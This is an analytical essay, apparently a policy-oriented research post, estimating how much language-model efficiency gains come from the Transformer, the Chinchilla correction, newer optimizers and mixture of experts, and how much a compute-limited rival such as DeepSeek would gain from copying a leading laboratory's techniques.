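Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to explain why language models seemed to have become so much more efficient. In the revised version of their study, the techniques they consider gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM by 2023, at the compute used for that year's leading models. The Transformer, with its compute budget split by Kaplan's rule, accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for a further factor of 3.7, and the other techniques together for a factor of about 2.6.

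Because these factors multiply, a fair comparison uses their logarithms. On that measure, the Transformer contributes 72 percent of the total gain and the Chinchilla correction 16 percent, or 88 percent together. The remaining 12 percent comes from all the other changes in the analysis, including mixture of experts, for which the analysis uses a constant twofold gain taken from earlier studies.

The first version, from November 2025, gave higher totals of 6,930 by 2023 and 21,400 by 2025. Those figures still circulate. The listing for ICML 2026, where Gundlach and colleagues presented the work, has the older total for 2023. The scale-dependent share hardly changed between versions.

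Even the revised total is within a factor of about 6.5 of the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues got by extrapolating the trend in published models. The remaining gap could come from better data, techniques outside the study, or errors in either estimate. In this explanation, though, most of the gain came from two ideas, whose value kept rising because developers kept building larger models, rather than from steady progress over time.

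### Progress measured from different starting points

The series of mixture-of-experts Transformers gained 63 percent a year on LSTMs, and nothing on ordinary Transformers, without any new invention. The compute of notable models grew about 4.2-fold a year, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so each year's model had a larger advantage over LSTMs. Its advantage over ordinary Transformers stayed the same, assuming that mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain at every level of compute.

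A thief's gain should be measured against the method it already uses. A laboratory still training LSTMs in 2023 would have gained a great deal from all the leaders' published techniques. A laboratory that already had Transformers and split its compute well between model size and data would have gained a factor of about 2.6 from the rest of the list. The larger number measures progress over the field's history, and no laboratory was in a position to gain all of it at once.

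*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* interprets the evidence similarly, as showing a gain from the Transformer itself and perhaps another tenfold gain since 2018 from changes to the core learning method. A tenfold gain would still matter a lot to a laboratory with little compute, but it is far smaller than a gain in the thousands.

Forethought used the first version's figures to estimate how much efficiency would have improved if compute had stayed the same. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain was 21,400-fold at the frontier, but it would have been only 155-fold for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. That developer's efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, compared with every 7 months at the frontier.

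Even the slower rate depends almost entirely on the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. If other changes contributed the same factor of 2.6 at this scale, the Transformer contributed a factor of about 60 to the total of 155. A developer who already had Transformers in 2017 and never went beyond 10¹⁸ FLOP would have seen efficiency double only about once every six years. Such slow progress fits the view that a training recipe is worth little without matching compute. Forethought concludes that limits on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities more than earlier estimates of progress implied.

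This conclusion, however, is about a fixed and very small amount of compute. If a laboratory has a tenth of the leaders' compute and keeps growing along with them, its gains trail theirs but rise at the same rate.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The experiments behind these totals stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP for the LSTM and at about 10¹⁸ for the Transformers. The 2023 total applies to budgets of around 10²², five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the study. Epoch AI considers this extrapolation the main reason for caution, because the relationship between gain and scale might change at larger budgets. Extrapolating that far also turns a small error in a slope into a very large error in the estimate.

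Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the 0.026 difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction. When they kept the lines fixed to the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the 2023 total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they let the whole line move, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is fairer because the lines behind the wider one no longer match the experiments, but it still spans a factor of about 74. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the progress in every case.

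The statistical error in each exponent is at most 0.001. The more serious worry is that the LSTM may have been set up badly in a way that got worse with size, which would look exactly like a lower exponent. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* warns that adjusting training settings wrongly as models grow produces a worse scaling law. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate at each size and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version they used. But most of the other settings came from a 2017 recipe for an LSTM with 10 million weights. They found one large improvement by removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. This lowered one model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that better settings could still narrow the gap.

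Two details of the set-up affect the comparison in opposite ways, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. Training adjusted the LSTM using only 32 tokens at a time, which would have made it harder for the model to learn connections across longer stretches. But the passages were only 128 tokens long, so the Transformer had little chance to benefit from long contexts, where Kaplan and colleagues had found its advantage.

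*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary Transformers with the xLSTM, a newer relative of the LSTM that also reads with a memory instead of attention but can process a passage in parallel during training. Across 672 training runs, with budgets from 2.8×10¹⁸ to 8.5×10²² FLOP, the xLSTM had the lower loss at every level of compute. An independent replication would be useful, because the team includes Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, and some of its members work at NXAI, a company that develops the xLSTM. If the result holds, the old LSTM scaled poorly because of its particular design rather than because it reads with a memory. The Transformer's gain also depends heavily on the starting point, since measured against an xLSTM it is below 1 over this whole range.

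Other evidence on exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, which found that Transformers also scale better than LSTMs on speech. They also cite studies that found no difference between various pairs of designs, and theorists who think that the exponent depends mostly on the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, give that theory some support. They trained Transformers on progressively simpler versions of language and found that the exponents changed steadily with the complexity of the text, so an exponent measured on one collection of text may not apply to another. This doesn't contradict the LSTM result, because both designs in that comparison were trained on the same text.

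The decomposition has this problem. The modern Transformer's exponent in the small experiments is 0.093, while the Chinchilla formula implies about 0.154 when the budget is split well. Hoffmann and colleagues also used different text from the small experiments and divided it into tokens differently. Multiplying a gain from one curve by a gain from the other is reasonable, but only as a rough estimate.

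Finally, the total doesn't include any measured gains from better training data or from methods applied after the main training. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, suspects that better data accounts for most software progress. If so, the 88 percent is a share of a total much smaller than all software progress, and the gains left out may depend on compute quite differently.

### What a rival with a tenth of the compute would gain

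The table uses the fitted lines to estimate how the gains shrink for a smaller laboratory. It starts from 1.3×10²² FLOP, the budget at which the Chinchilla correction has the gain of 3.7 used in the 2023 total. The first row shows the combined gain of the Transformer and the correction over an LSTM. The second row shows the gain of the correction alone, for a laboratory that already has Transformers.

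| Technique | Gain at 1.3×10²² FLOP | Gain with a tenth of that | Gain with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with the Chinchilla split, compared with an LSTM | 1,300 | 610 | 290 |
| Chinchilla split, compared with Kaplan's | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The rival gets a little under half of the leader's gain from the first row. In effective compute, measured against the LSTM, a tenfold gap grows to about 21-fold once both have the techniques. If the rival had stayed with LSTMs, the gap would have been 13,000-fold. So the Transformer favoured whoever had the most compute, but copying it was still by far the best thing a smaller laboratory could do.

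Even a poor copy could help. Forethought suggests that if nobody had found the Transformer until 2026, a terrible first attempt might still be 100 times better than an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one. With a gain that large, a thief can miss most of the details and still come out well ahead, whereas a technique that gives a 1.3-fold gain leaves much less room for mistakes.

The Chinchilla correction is a less clear case. The second row counts the compute a laboratory could save while keeping the same loss. A laboratory that instead spends its full budget on a better model gains more from the correction. Under Kaplan's rule, the leader would need about 7 times as much compute to match its new model, and the rival about 2.5 times as much. The gap in effective compute then grows from 10-fold to 28-fold. The rival's gain is still large for the theft of a single sentence, provided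 it has the extra text. With a tenth of the compute, it would need roughly a third as much text as the leader.

These budgets are small by current standards. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute of the largest known run in mid-2026 has about 5×10²⁵ FLOP, almost 4,000 times the leader's budget in the table. According to the formula, the old splitting rule would waste nearly all of the compute at that size. Only students and hobbyists now do runs small enough for the correction to make no difference, and even a company or country with relatively little compute can do much larger ones.

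Unlike the Transformer, the next secret might help only at much larger amounts of compute. The lines for the modern Transformer and the LSTM, extended backwards, cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, above which the Transformer is better. Every serious language model since 2017 has used far more compute than that. Suppose a successor improved on the Transformer as steeply as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, but broke even at 10²⁴ FLOP. A leader with 5×10²⁶ FLOP would gain a factor of about 11, and a rival with a tenth of that compute would gain about 4.6. If the successor broke even at 10²⁶ FLOP instead, the leader's factor would be 1.9 and the rival's 0.8, so the rival should keep its old method until it had at least doubled its compute.

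## Small design changes that work at any size, or best in small models

Modern language models also rely on many smaller techniques, some of them older than the Transformer. None helps nearly as much as the Transformer itself, but some may help as much in a small training run as in a large one, which would make them useful to a rival with few chips. *LLM-e Guess* (Foley, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these techniques at two model sizes. Gundlach and colleagues cite the paper under its revised title, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, with Jack Sanderson as first author.

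### What the five techniques do

Attention on its own ignores word order, so it would treat "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same way. The original Transformer solved this by adding a pattern of numbers to each token to mark its position. Rotary position embeddings rotate each token's query and key by an angle that grows with its position. When attention compares a query at position m with a key at position n, their positions affect the result only through the distance between them, m − n. The rotation adds no weights and almost no computation.

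Layer normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, which makes training faster and more stable. For each token, it takes the list of numbers x that a layer works on and computes

normalized x = (x − mean of the list) / standard deviation of the list

An older method, batch normalization, took the mean and standard deviation over a group of training examples, which works less reliably for text.

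FlashAttention changes how a chip computes attention without changing the result. A modern AI chip calculates much faster than it can move numbers in and out of its main memory, so during ordinary attention it spends much of its time waiting for data. FlashAttention splits the work into blocks that fit in a small, fast memory next to the processor.

Multi-query attention reduces the memory needed to run a trained model. A Transformer performs attention many times in parallel, in units called heads, and each head normally has its own keys and values (the values hold the information that attention passes on). While generating text, the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share one set, which divides the storage needed by the number of heads. For example, a model with 80 layers of 64 heads, 128 numbers in each key and each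 value, and two bytes per number normally needs 262 gigabytes to store a conversation of 100,000 tokens, but only about 4 gigabytes with multi-query attention.

Sparse attention compares each token in a passage of n tokens with only about √n earlier ones. This pattern still lets information from any token reach any later one through a few intermediate tokens. The saving is much greater in long texts. Each token needs about 23 comparisons instead of up to 512 in a passage of 512 tokens, and about 316 instead of up to 100,000 in a passage of 100,000.

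### Measured gains at two sizes

Foley and colleagues call a technique compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute. They call it compute-dependent if it does little or does harm at low compute but helps a lot at high compute. They class rotary embeddings, layer normalization and FlashAttention as independent, and the Transformer, multi-query attention and sparse attention as dependent. Methods that mainly make larger runs possible, such as ways of spreading training over many chips, fall outside both classes.

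For the experiments, they trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and about 110 million weights. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. They took the unmodified model's loss at the end as the target, and counted the steps a modified model needed to reach it:

gain = 50,000 / steps the modified model needed

A model that reached the target after 25,000 steps would have a gain of 2. If a modified model never reached the target, the paper used that model's best loss instead and compared how quickly the two models reached it.

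| Technique | Class | Gain at about 50 million weights | Gain at about 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

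The name "compute-independent" fits these results badly. When the model roughly doubled in size, the combined gain of the three techniques fell by almost half, from 3.48 to 1.80. The figure for multi-query attention rose from 0.67 to 0.93 and the figure for sparse attention from 0.52 to 0.96, so both went from clearly harmful to nearly neutral.

If the first three techniques really lost value that fast, they would be ideal for a laboratory with little compute. The larger run used about 2.2 times as much compute as the smaller one, but if both runs used the three techniques, its lead in effective compute would shrink to about 1.1 times. If the same trend continued, the combined gain would disappear at about 220 million weights. Developers use these techniques in models thousands of times larger than that, so the trend can't continue for long. Two sizes this close together also provide very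 little evidence about a leader and a rival whose compute differs tenfold.

The fixed number of steps also makes the two columns hard to compare. A full-size run of the same code takes about 600,000 steps to finish learning, twelve times as many as these runs had. Larger models need more text, so the 110-million-weight model probably stopped further from the end of its training than the small one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* warns against such comparisons because the ranking of two methods can reverse late in training as the learning rate falls.

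Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and multi-query attention 3.535, both lower than the unmodified model's 3.542. Both therefore reached the target within 50,000 steps, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1, not the published 0.96 and 0.93. If the losses are right, sparse attention was already helping at 110 million weights and ended with a lower loss than layer normalization.

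### What a count of training steps leaves out

More basically, neither of the "dependent" techniques in the experiments is meant to reduce the number of training steps. Multi-query attention speeds up the finished model. In the 2019 tests that introduced it, it cut the time to write a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, about a twelfth, but hardly changed training speed. Foley and colleagues report these figures, but their own experiments measured only training. A developer would expect a training gain near 1 at any size, so that result doesn't show whether the technique becomes more valuable in large runs. Anyone can calculate the memory saving for a large model from its number of heads, without training one.

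Sparse attention has a similar problem. The experiments assume that every step takes the same amount of computing for a given model size, but the purpose of sparse attention is to reduce the computing each step needs. Its benefit also depends more on the length of the text than on the size of the training run. A laboratory with few chips that wanted a model for long documents might gain more from it than a leading laboratory training on short passages.

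FlashAttention's benefit also differs from its measured gain. Its gain by the count of steps was about 1, as expected for a method that leaves the calculation unchanged. But training time fell from 106 to 83 minutes for the small model, a speed-up of 1.3 times, and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one, a speed-up of 1.5 times. Saving chip time helps a laboratory short of chips, even if the number of FLOP stays the same. The method depends on the memory layout of modern graphics chips, so a rival with a different kind of chip might have to rework it.

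### Testing the parts one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested components more carefully on an even smaller Transformer, with 3.6 million weights. They changed one part at a time, tried several learning rates for each version, and measured how much compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
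| Rotary instead of the original position embeddings | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function applied inside each layer, instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalization, instead of the standard form | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 |

Every gain is below 2, and a few changes account for most of the total. The location of the normalization step matters far more than the choice between two kinds of normalization. The gain for rotary embeddings is within the range of other estimates, 1.1 to 1.7. It probably depends on passage length, which was only 128 tokens here.

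Multiplying such figures exaggerates the changes' combined effect. For all the tested improvements, including the switch from the LSTM, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured combined gain was 7.9. For four changes made to the Transformer since 2017, they multiply to 3.55, but the measured combined gain was only 1.33. These combined measurements are rough. They come from curves fitted to many runs, and comparing individual training runs gives 5.9 instead of 7.9, and 2.7 instead of 1.33.

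Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with an analogy. A Ford Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the car's other parts weren't designed for it. Using this swap to measure the value of modern engines would overestimate it. Removing one part from a modern training recipe may likewise do disproportionate damage, because developers have chosen the other parts to work with it. A thief who adds one stolen part to an older recipe may therefore gain less than the leader's own tests indicate.

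The earlier comparison of the modern and Retro Transformers is better evidence of how these gains change with compute than the two GPT-2 sizes are. The two Transformer designs differ only in the four changes, and their scaling exponents are so close that the gain grows by only about 11 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would get about 90 percent of the leader's gain, so the changes are practically scale-independent. However, the models compared are tiny, and nobody has published the same comparison at the size of a modern training run.

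### Newer optimizers

The optimizer is the best place to look for a gain that shrinks with size, because researchers have tested it in much larger models and still disagree. Most developers use AdamW. At each training step, the computer works out the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. AdamW keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, and another of its square, and moves the weight by

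− learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

The Adam optimizer treats every weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the whole grid of weights in a layer at once. A few strong patterns usually dominate the update to such a grid, and Muon makes all the patterns closer in strength so that the model also learns the weaker ones. Shampoo and SOAP are related methods.

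*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, the study in which the gain of such methods fell from 1.4 to 1.1 as models grew, compared eleven optimizers in models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. Its main innovation was to tune AdamW as thoroughly as the other optimizers. In a 100-million-weight model trained with the widely copied GPT-3 settings, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. Many claims of a twofold gain therefore rested on comparisons with a badly tuned baseline. At 1.2 billion weights, the remaining advantage no longer improved scores on tests of reading and reasoning. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

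The study also found that, at a given model size, the gains from Muon, SOAP and a similar method called Kron grew with the amount of training text. Since a larger budget usually buys both a larger model and more text, this growth partly offsets the decline in gains as models get larger.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* finds a steady gain of about 1.4 and attributes the shrinkage to settings that did not suit the larger models. It recommends rules such as reducing weight decay (a slight shrinking of all the weights at each step) in proportion to the width of the network. The paper also shows that the studies disagree so easily because loss falls very slowly with compute, so a 2 percent error in the loss can change the estimated compute by 40 percent.

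Other papers report larger gains. *Muon* (2025) found that the optimizer needed only 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's compute, and that its advantage grew slightly with model size. But it used a shortcut for carrying AdamW's settings over to Muon that is incorrect according to the hyperparameter study. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) measured a gain of 1.55 for Muon and 2.01 for a newer variant, but both at a single level of loss, so the results don't show how the gain changes with model size.

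Tuning also explains much of the apparent progress in refinements to Muon. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that a new way of setting the weight decay lost about 90 percent of its advantage in small models once the ordinary version had equally good settings. The remainder grew from 10 to 21 percent of the original advantage as model size increased eightfold. A rival that tested this refinement only in a small run would probably dismiss it.

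In theory, a better optimizer could also improve the scaling exponent, which would make the gain grow with scale. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, tested this in a simplified mathematical model that trains only the last layer of a network. On data with statistics like those of language, the exponent was 0.31 for a stand-in for Muon and 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW. These exponents describe how loss falls with the number of weights, not with compute, and the stand-ins omit important parts of both optimizers. Ramani and Jain say it is an open question whether the effect carries over to large language models.

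A technique that saves compute may not save time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon beat AdamW in all 20 comparisons with equal data, but AdamW reached good results sooner on language models because a standard version of Muon spent over half of the training time on its own calculations. Muon also suffered more when settings were chosen at random. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested much larger models, with 1.3 to 15 billion weights, of the kind behind many image generators. Muon kept its advantage per step at every size, but its slower steps cancelled some or all of it. Good engineering can reduce the extra work to under 10 percent, according to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, so a thief would want the leader's code as well as the idea.

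On balance, the evidence favours a gain of between 1.1 and 1.5 times for a well-tuned optimizer, and the gain doesn't reliably rise or fall with model size. The Chinese company Moonshot trained its trillion-weight model Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, so the method at least works at that size, but we can't tell from this how much compute it saved.

The dispute over whether the gain shrinks as models grow has little bearing on how a rival with little computing power compares with the laboratory it copied, because both could train large models. At 20 tokens per weight, a rival with 5×10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the largest known run, could train a model with about 650 billion weights. That is more than 500 times larger than the biggest model in the study that found shrinking gains. If the gain disappears at around 7 billion weights, only developers of smaller models would benefit, and neither laboratory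 would get it at this scale. If the gain stays at a factor of 1.4, both would get it.

### What is left to steal

All five techniques in the GPT-2 tests were public by 2022, and Muon is public too. A competent laboratory already has them, so a thief would gain only from similar improvements that the leader has kept secret. These may also be the easiest secrets to find independently because, as Foley and colleagues point out, techniques that work at small scale need less compute to test. That also lets a richer laboratory test more of them.

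In the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a co-author of the paper, calls such gains "small peanuts" compared with those from compute-dependent techniques. But a company may have many of them. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that every frontier company regularly finds compute-equivalent gains, often of about 1.2x, sometimes of about 2x and very occasionally of about 10x.

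Suppose a thief obtains ten secrets with a gain of 1.2 each. Multiplied together, the gains would come to 6.2. If they overlap as much as the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the real total would be between 1.5 and 4. The compute used in frontier training runs grows by that much in three to ten months. The stolen techniques would help a laboratory that can't buy more chips, but they would not make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, especially as the leader uses the same techniques.

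The leader's tuning rules might help a rival as much as any of these design changes, since a better learning rate alone could double the efficiency of a standard recipe. The settings from the leader's largest run would be much less useful, because the best learning rate, batch size and weight decay for AdamW all change with the size of the model and the amount of text. A rival with a smaller run would need the rules for adjusting them.

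## Mixture of experts and DeepSeek-V3: a large-scale technique used by a constrained laboratory

Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture of experts as giving the same twofold gain at every scale. Two studies of the technique itself found larger gains that grow with compute, which would make it more useful to leading laboratories than to rivals with little compute. Yet its best-known success came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under American export controls on chips.

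### How a model chooses its experts

In each layer of an ordinary, or dense, Transformer, a feed-forward network follows attention and processes each token separately. These networks hold most of the model's weights, and the model uses all of those weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few experts for each token.

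DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 256 such experts in almost every layer, plus one shared expert that works on every token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the router compares the list of numbers u that represents a token with a list e that belongs to each expert:

score = sigmoid(u · e)

The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Training adjusts e along with the model's other parameters, so nobody decides in advance what each expert is for.

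A router can easily end up sending most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead relied mainly on a small bias for each expert, which affects only which eight experts the router picks for each token. After each training step, the software lowered each overloaded expert's bias by 0.001 and raised each underused expert's bias by the same amount.

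### Less arithmetic, more memory and communication

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. At six operations per active weight per token, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. Training a dense model with 671 billion weights on the same tokens would have taken 18 times as much.

The memory needed does not fall in the same way, because the next token may go to any expert. During training, DeepSeek stored a precise copy of each weight, its gradient and the optimizer's two running averages, which together take 12 bytes per weight. The whole model therefore needs about 8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 100 of DeepSeek's chips. A dense model with 37 billion weights would need six chips.

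Mixture of experts also requires chips to exchange data. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so each token's data had to travel to its experts and back at every layer. Links within a server carried 160 gigabytes a second, but links between servers carried only 50. DeepSeek's engineers estimated that communication would take about as long as calculation.

To deal with this, they sent each token to at most four servers, wrote their own communication code, and scheduled the work so that one batch of data travelled while the chip was calculating on another. They also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. The chip was the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips to comply with the export controls. Mixture of experts therefore relied most heavily on the links that the controls had weakened.

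### Why the estimates range from 2 to 20

Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture of experts themselves, because routing and balancing are hard to get right in very small models. Their figure of 2 is an upper bound based on earlier comparisons. One of these found slightly less than 2, and another found substantially less. They acknowledged that newer ways of choosing the number of experts might make the gain depend on scale.

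*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) directly measured the gain from using a mixture of experts instead of a dense model. The team, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion weights, mostly on budgets between 10¹⁸ and 3×10²⁰ FLOP. They worked out suitable learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes for each budget, separately for the two kinds of model. The gain rose as the share of active experts fell, down to 0.8 percent, the lowest share they tried. Making the experts smaller increased the gain up to a point, then reduced it.

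A formula fitted to these runs predicts a gain of just over 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates about 3 percent of its experts. To test this, the team trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a dense model with 6.1 billion weights, and a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion weights, of which 0.85 billion were active. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, although the mixture of experts used about a seventh of the compute. It also scored slightly higher on average across a wide range of tests, 45.5 against 44.0. But on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 35.7 against the dense model's 48.0, so a gain measured by loss may not apply to every skill.

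Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) give the highest estimate, in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They ran more than 100 experiments and fitted a version of the Chinchilla loss formula with an extra term for the size of the experts. By their formula, a mixture of experts trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and this advantage grows to more than 40 times above 10²⁵ FLOP. Their largest model had 3.7 billion weights, of which about 85 million were active, and no run used more than 130 billion tokens. The largest run therefore used less than 10²⁰ FLOP, so the 40-fold advantage is an extrapolation over more than five orders of magnitude.

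Tian and colleagues give two main reasons why their gains are smaller. Krajewski and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, which can put one type of model at a disadvantage, and their models activated a smaller share of the experts. I find the estimate of 7 more convincing because it comes from better-tuned runs and passed a test at a larger scale. Both studies count only FLOP, which leaves out most of the time and money spent on memory and communication, so the saving in time or money is probably smaller.

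An earlier study by Clark and colleagues (2022) concluded the opposite, that the advantage shrinks as models grow and eventually disappears. Both later teams attribute this to the study training every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. Mixtures of experts need more text than dense models before their advantage appears, so the largest ones in that study were badly undertrained. In one set-up that Tian and colleagues tested, the best mixture of experts at 10²² FLOP would use about 1.8 times as much text as the best dense model, so a rival that copied the technique would also need more text.

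### How quickly the gain grows

For a model that activates 3.1 percent of its experts and has experts of the best size, the formula from Tian and colleagues simplifies to

gain = 7.2 × (C / 10²²)^0.10

where C is the training budget. The two gains that Krajewski and colleagues report fit

gain = 20 × (C / 10²⁰)^0.06

The last column of the table shows how much of a leader's gain a rival with a tenth of the compute would get.

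| Estimate | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP | Gain at 10²² | Gain at 10²⁵ | Rival's share of the leader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Tian and colleagues | 4.6 | 7.2 | 14.5 | 79% |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20 | 26 | 40 | 87% |

In both scaling studies, the gain from mixtures of experts rises only slowly with compute. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.15 or 1.26, compared with 2.4 for the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. If a leader and a rival with a tenth of its compute both switched from dense models to mixtures of experts, the leader's advantage in effective compute would grow only from 10 times to between 11 and 13 times. Forethought, however, compares the same three estimates and concludes that the gain depends strongly on scale.

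Theory does not settle whether the gain from mixture of experts must grow with computing power. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and leaves its exponents unchanged. Under those conditions, the gain would be about the same at every compute budget.

The leader's settings might also work badly in a smaller run. Krajewski and colleagues found that larger compute budgets favour smaller experts. The best expert size was one-eighth that of an ordinary feed-forward network at 3×10¹⁸ FLOP, and one-sixty-fourth at 6×10²⁴ FLOP. In a very small model, experts that tiny made the results worse because the router had more weights than the active experts. Tian and colleagues, however, found that the best size hardly changed with the compute budget, which would make the leader's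 settings easier to copy.

### The other techniques in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek combined mixture of experts with several other techniques, including multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory that a finished model needs for its keys and values. It compresses each token's keys and values into one short list of numbers, from which each attention head can rebuild its own. Multi-query attention, by contrast, makes all the heads share one set. V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, whereas ordinary attention with the same 128 heads would store 32,768. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) puts the saving lower, at up to 93.3 percent. Using less memory lets the same chips handle more users or longer documents.

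DeepSeek saved training time by doing most of V3's heavy calculations with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed of the 16-bit arithmetic most developers used. Eight bits can represent only a narrow range of values, so one unusually large number can make the rounding less accurate for all the others that share its scale. To limit this error, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale and added up the results at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit training.

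DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the next two tokens at each position instead of just the next one, which gives the model more to learn from the same text. After training, developers can remove the module that predicts the second token or use it to generate text faster.

Several of these methods depend on particular hardware. The 8-bit method needs chips that support 8-bit arithmetic, and DeepSeek designed its communication code around the links in its own cluster. A rival with different chips could reuse the ideas but would have to redo much of the engineering.

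### The elevenfold estimate

DeepSeek-V3's full training run took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model released five months earlier with similar or slightly worse results, took 30.84 million H100 GPU hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of *LLM-e Guess*, divides the second figure by the first to estimate a roughly 11-fold gain.

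They warn that the chips differed and that V3 used many new techniques at once, so the figure can't be attributed to mixture of experts alone. They consider a gain of about 7, from an earlier comparison at equal compute per token, a more reliable estimate for that technique. The two models also learned from different text. DeepSeek trained the chat version of V3 partly on the outputs of a model from its DeepSeek-R1 series, which specialises in reasoning, so a comparison of the finished assistants includes the benefit of distillation.

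The number of active weights explains most of the difference in chip-hours. Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. The two runs therefore performed about the same number of operations per chip-hour. If 8-bit arithmetic made V3's calculations faster, other delays must have offset most of the time saved.

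Entering V3's design and compute budget into the formula from Tian and colleagues gives a gain of roughly 11 to 12 times. If that is right, mixture of experts would account for the whole elevenfold difference, and the other techniques would have added nothing to training efficiency. I put little weight on the match, because V3's compute budget is about 10,000 times larger than those used to derive the formula. Still, it makes an elevenfold gain easier to explain. Mixture of experts was already public, and Meta had chosen not to use it for Llama.

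V3's reported cost of 5.576 million dollars attracted even more attention than its chip-hours. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the cluster's 2,048 chips. It would be a fair estimate of what a thief with the complete recipe, the data and working code would pay in rent to repeat the final run, but DeepSeek spent more than that to develop the recipe.

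### The dispute over export controls

In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, many commentators took its success as proof that the export controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use limited computing resources more efficiently. On this view, better techniques can substitute for chips. Sanderson and colleagues conclude more narrowly that even the most effective hardware controls cannot stop progress completely.

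V3's success is limited evidence against the export controls because DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia chips that were legal to sell to China until October 2023. It doesn't show what a laboratory could do without good chips. DeepSeek's chief executive also said that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been, which suggests that efficiency had not made the chips unnecessary.

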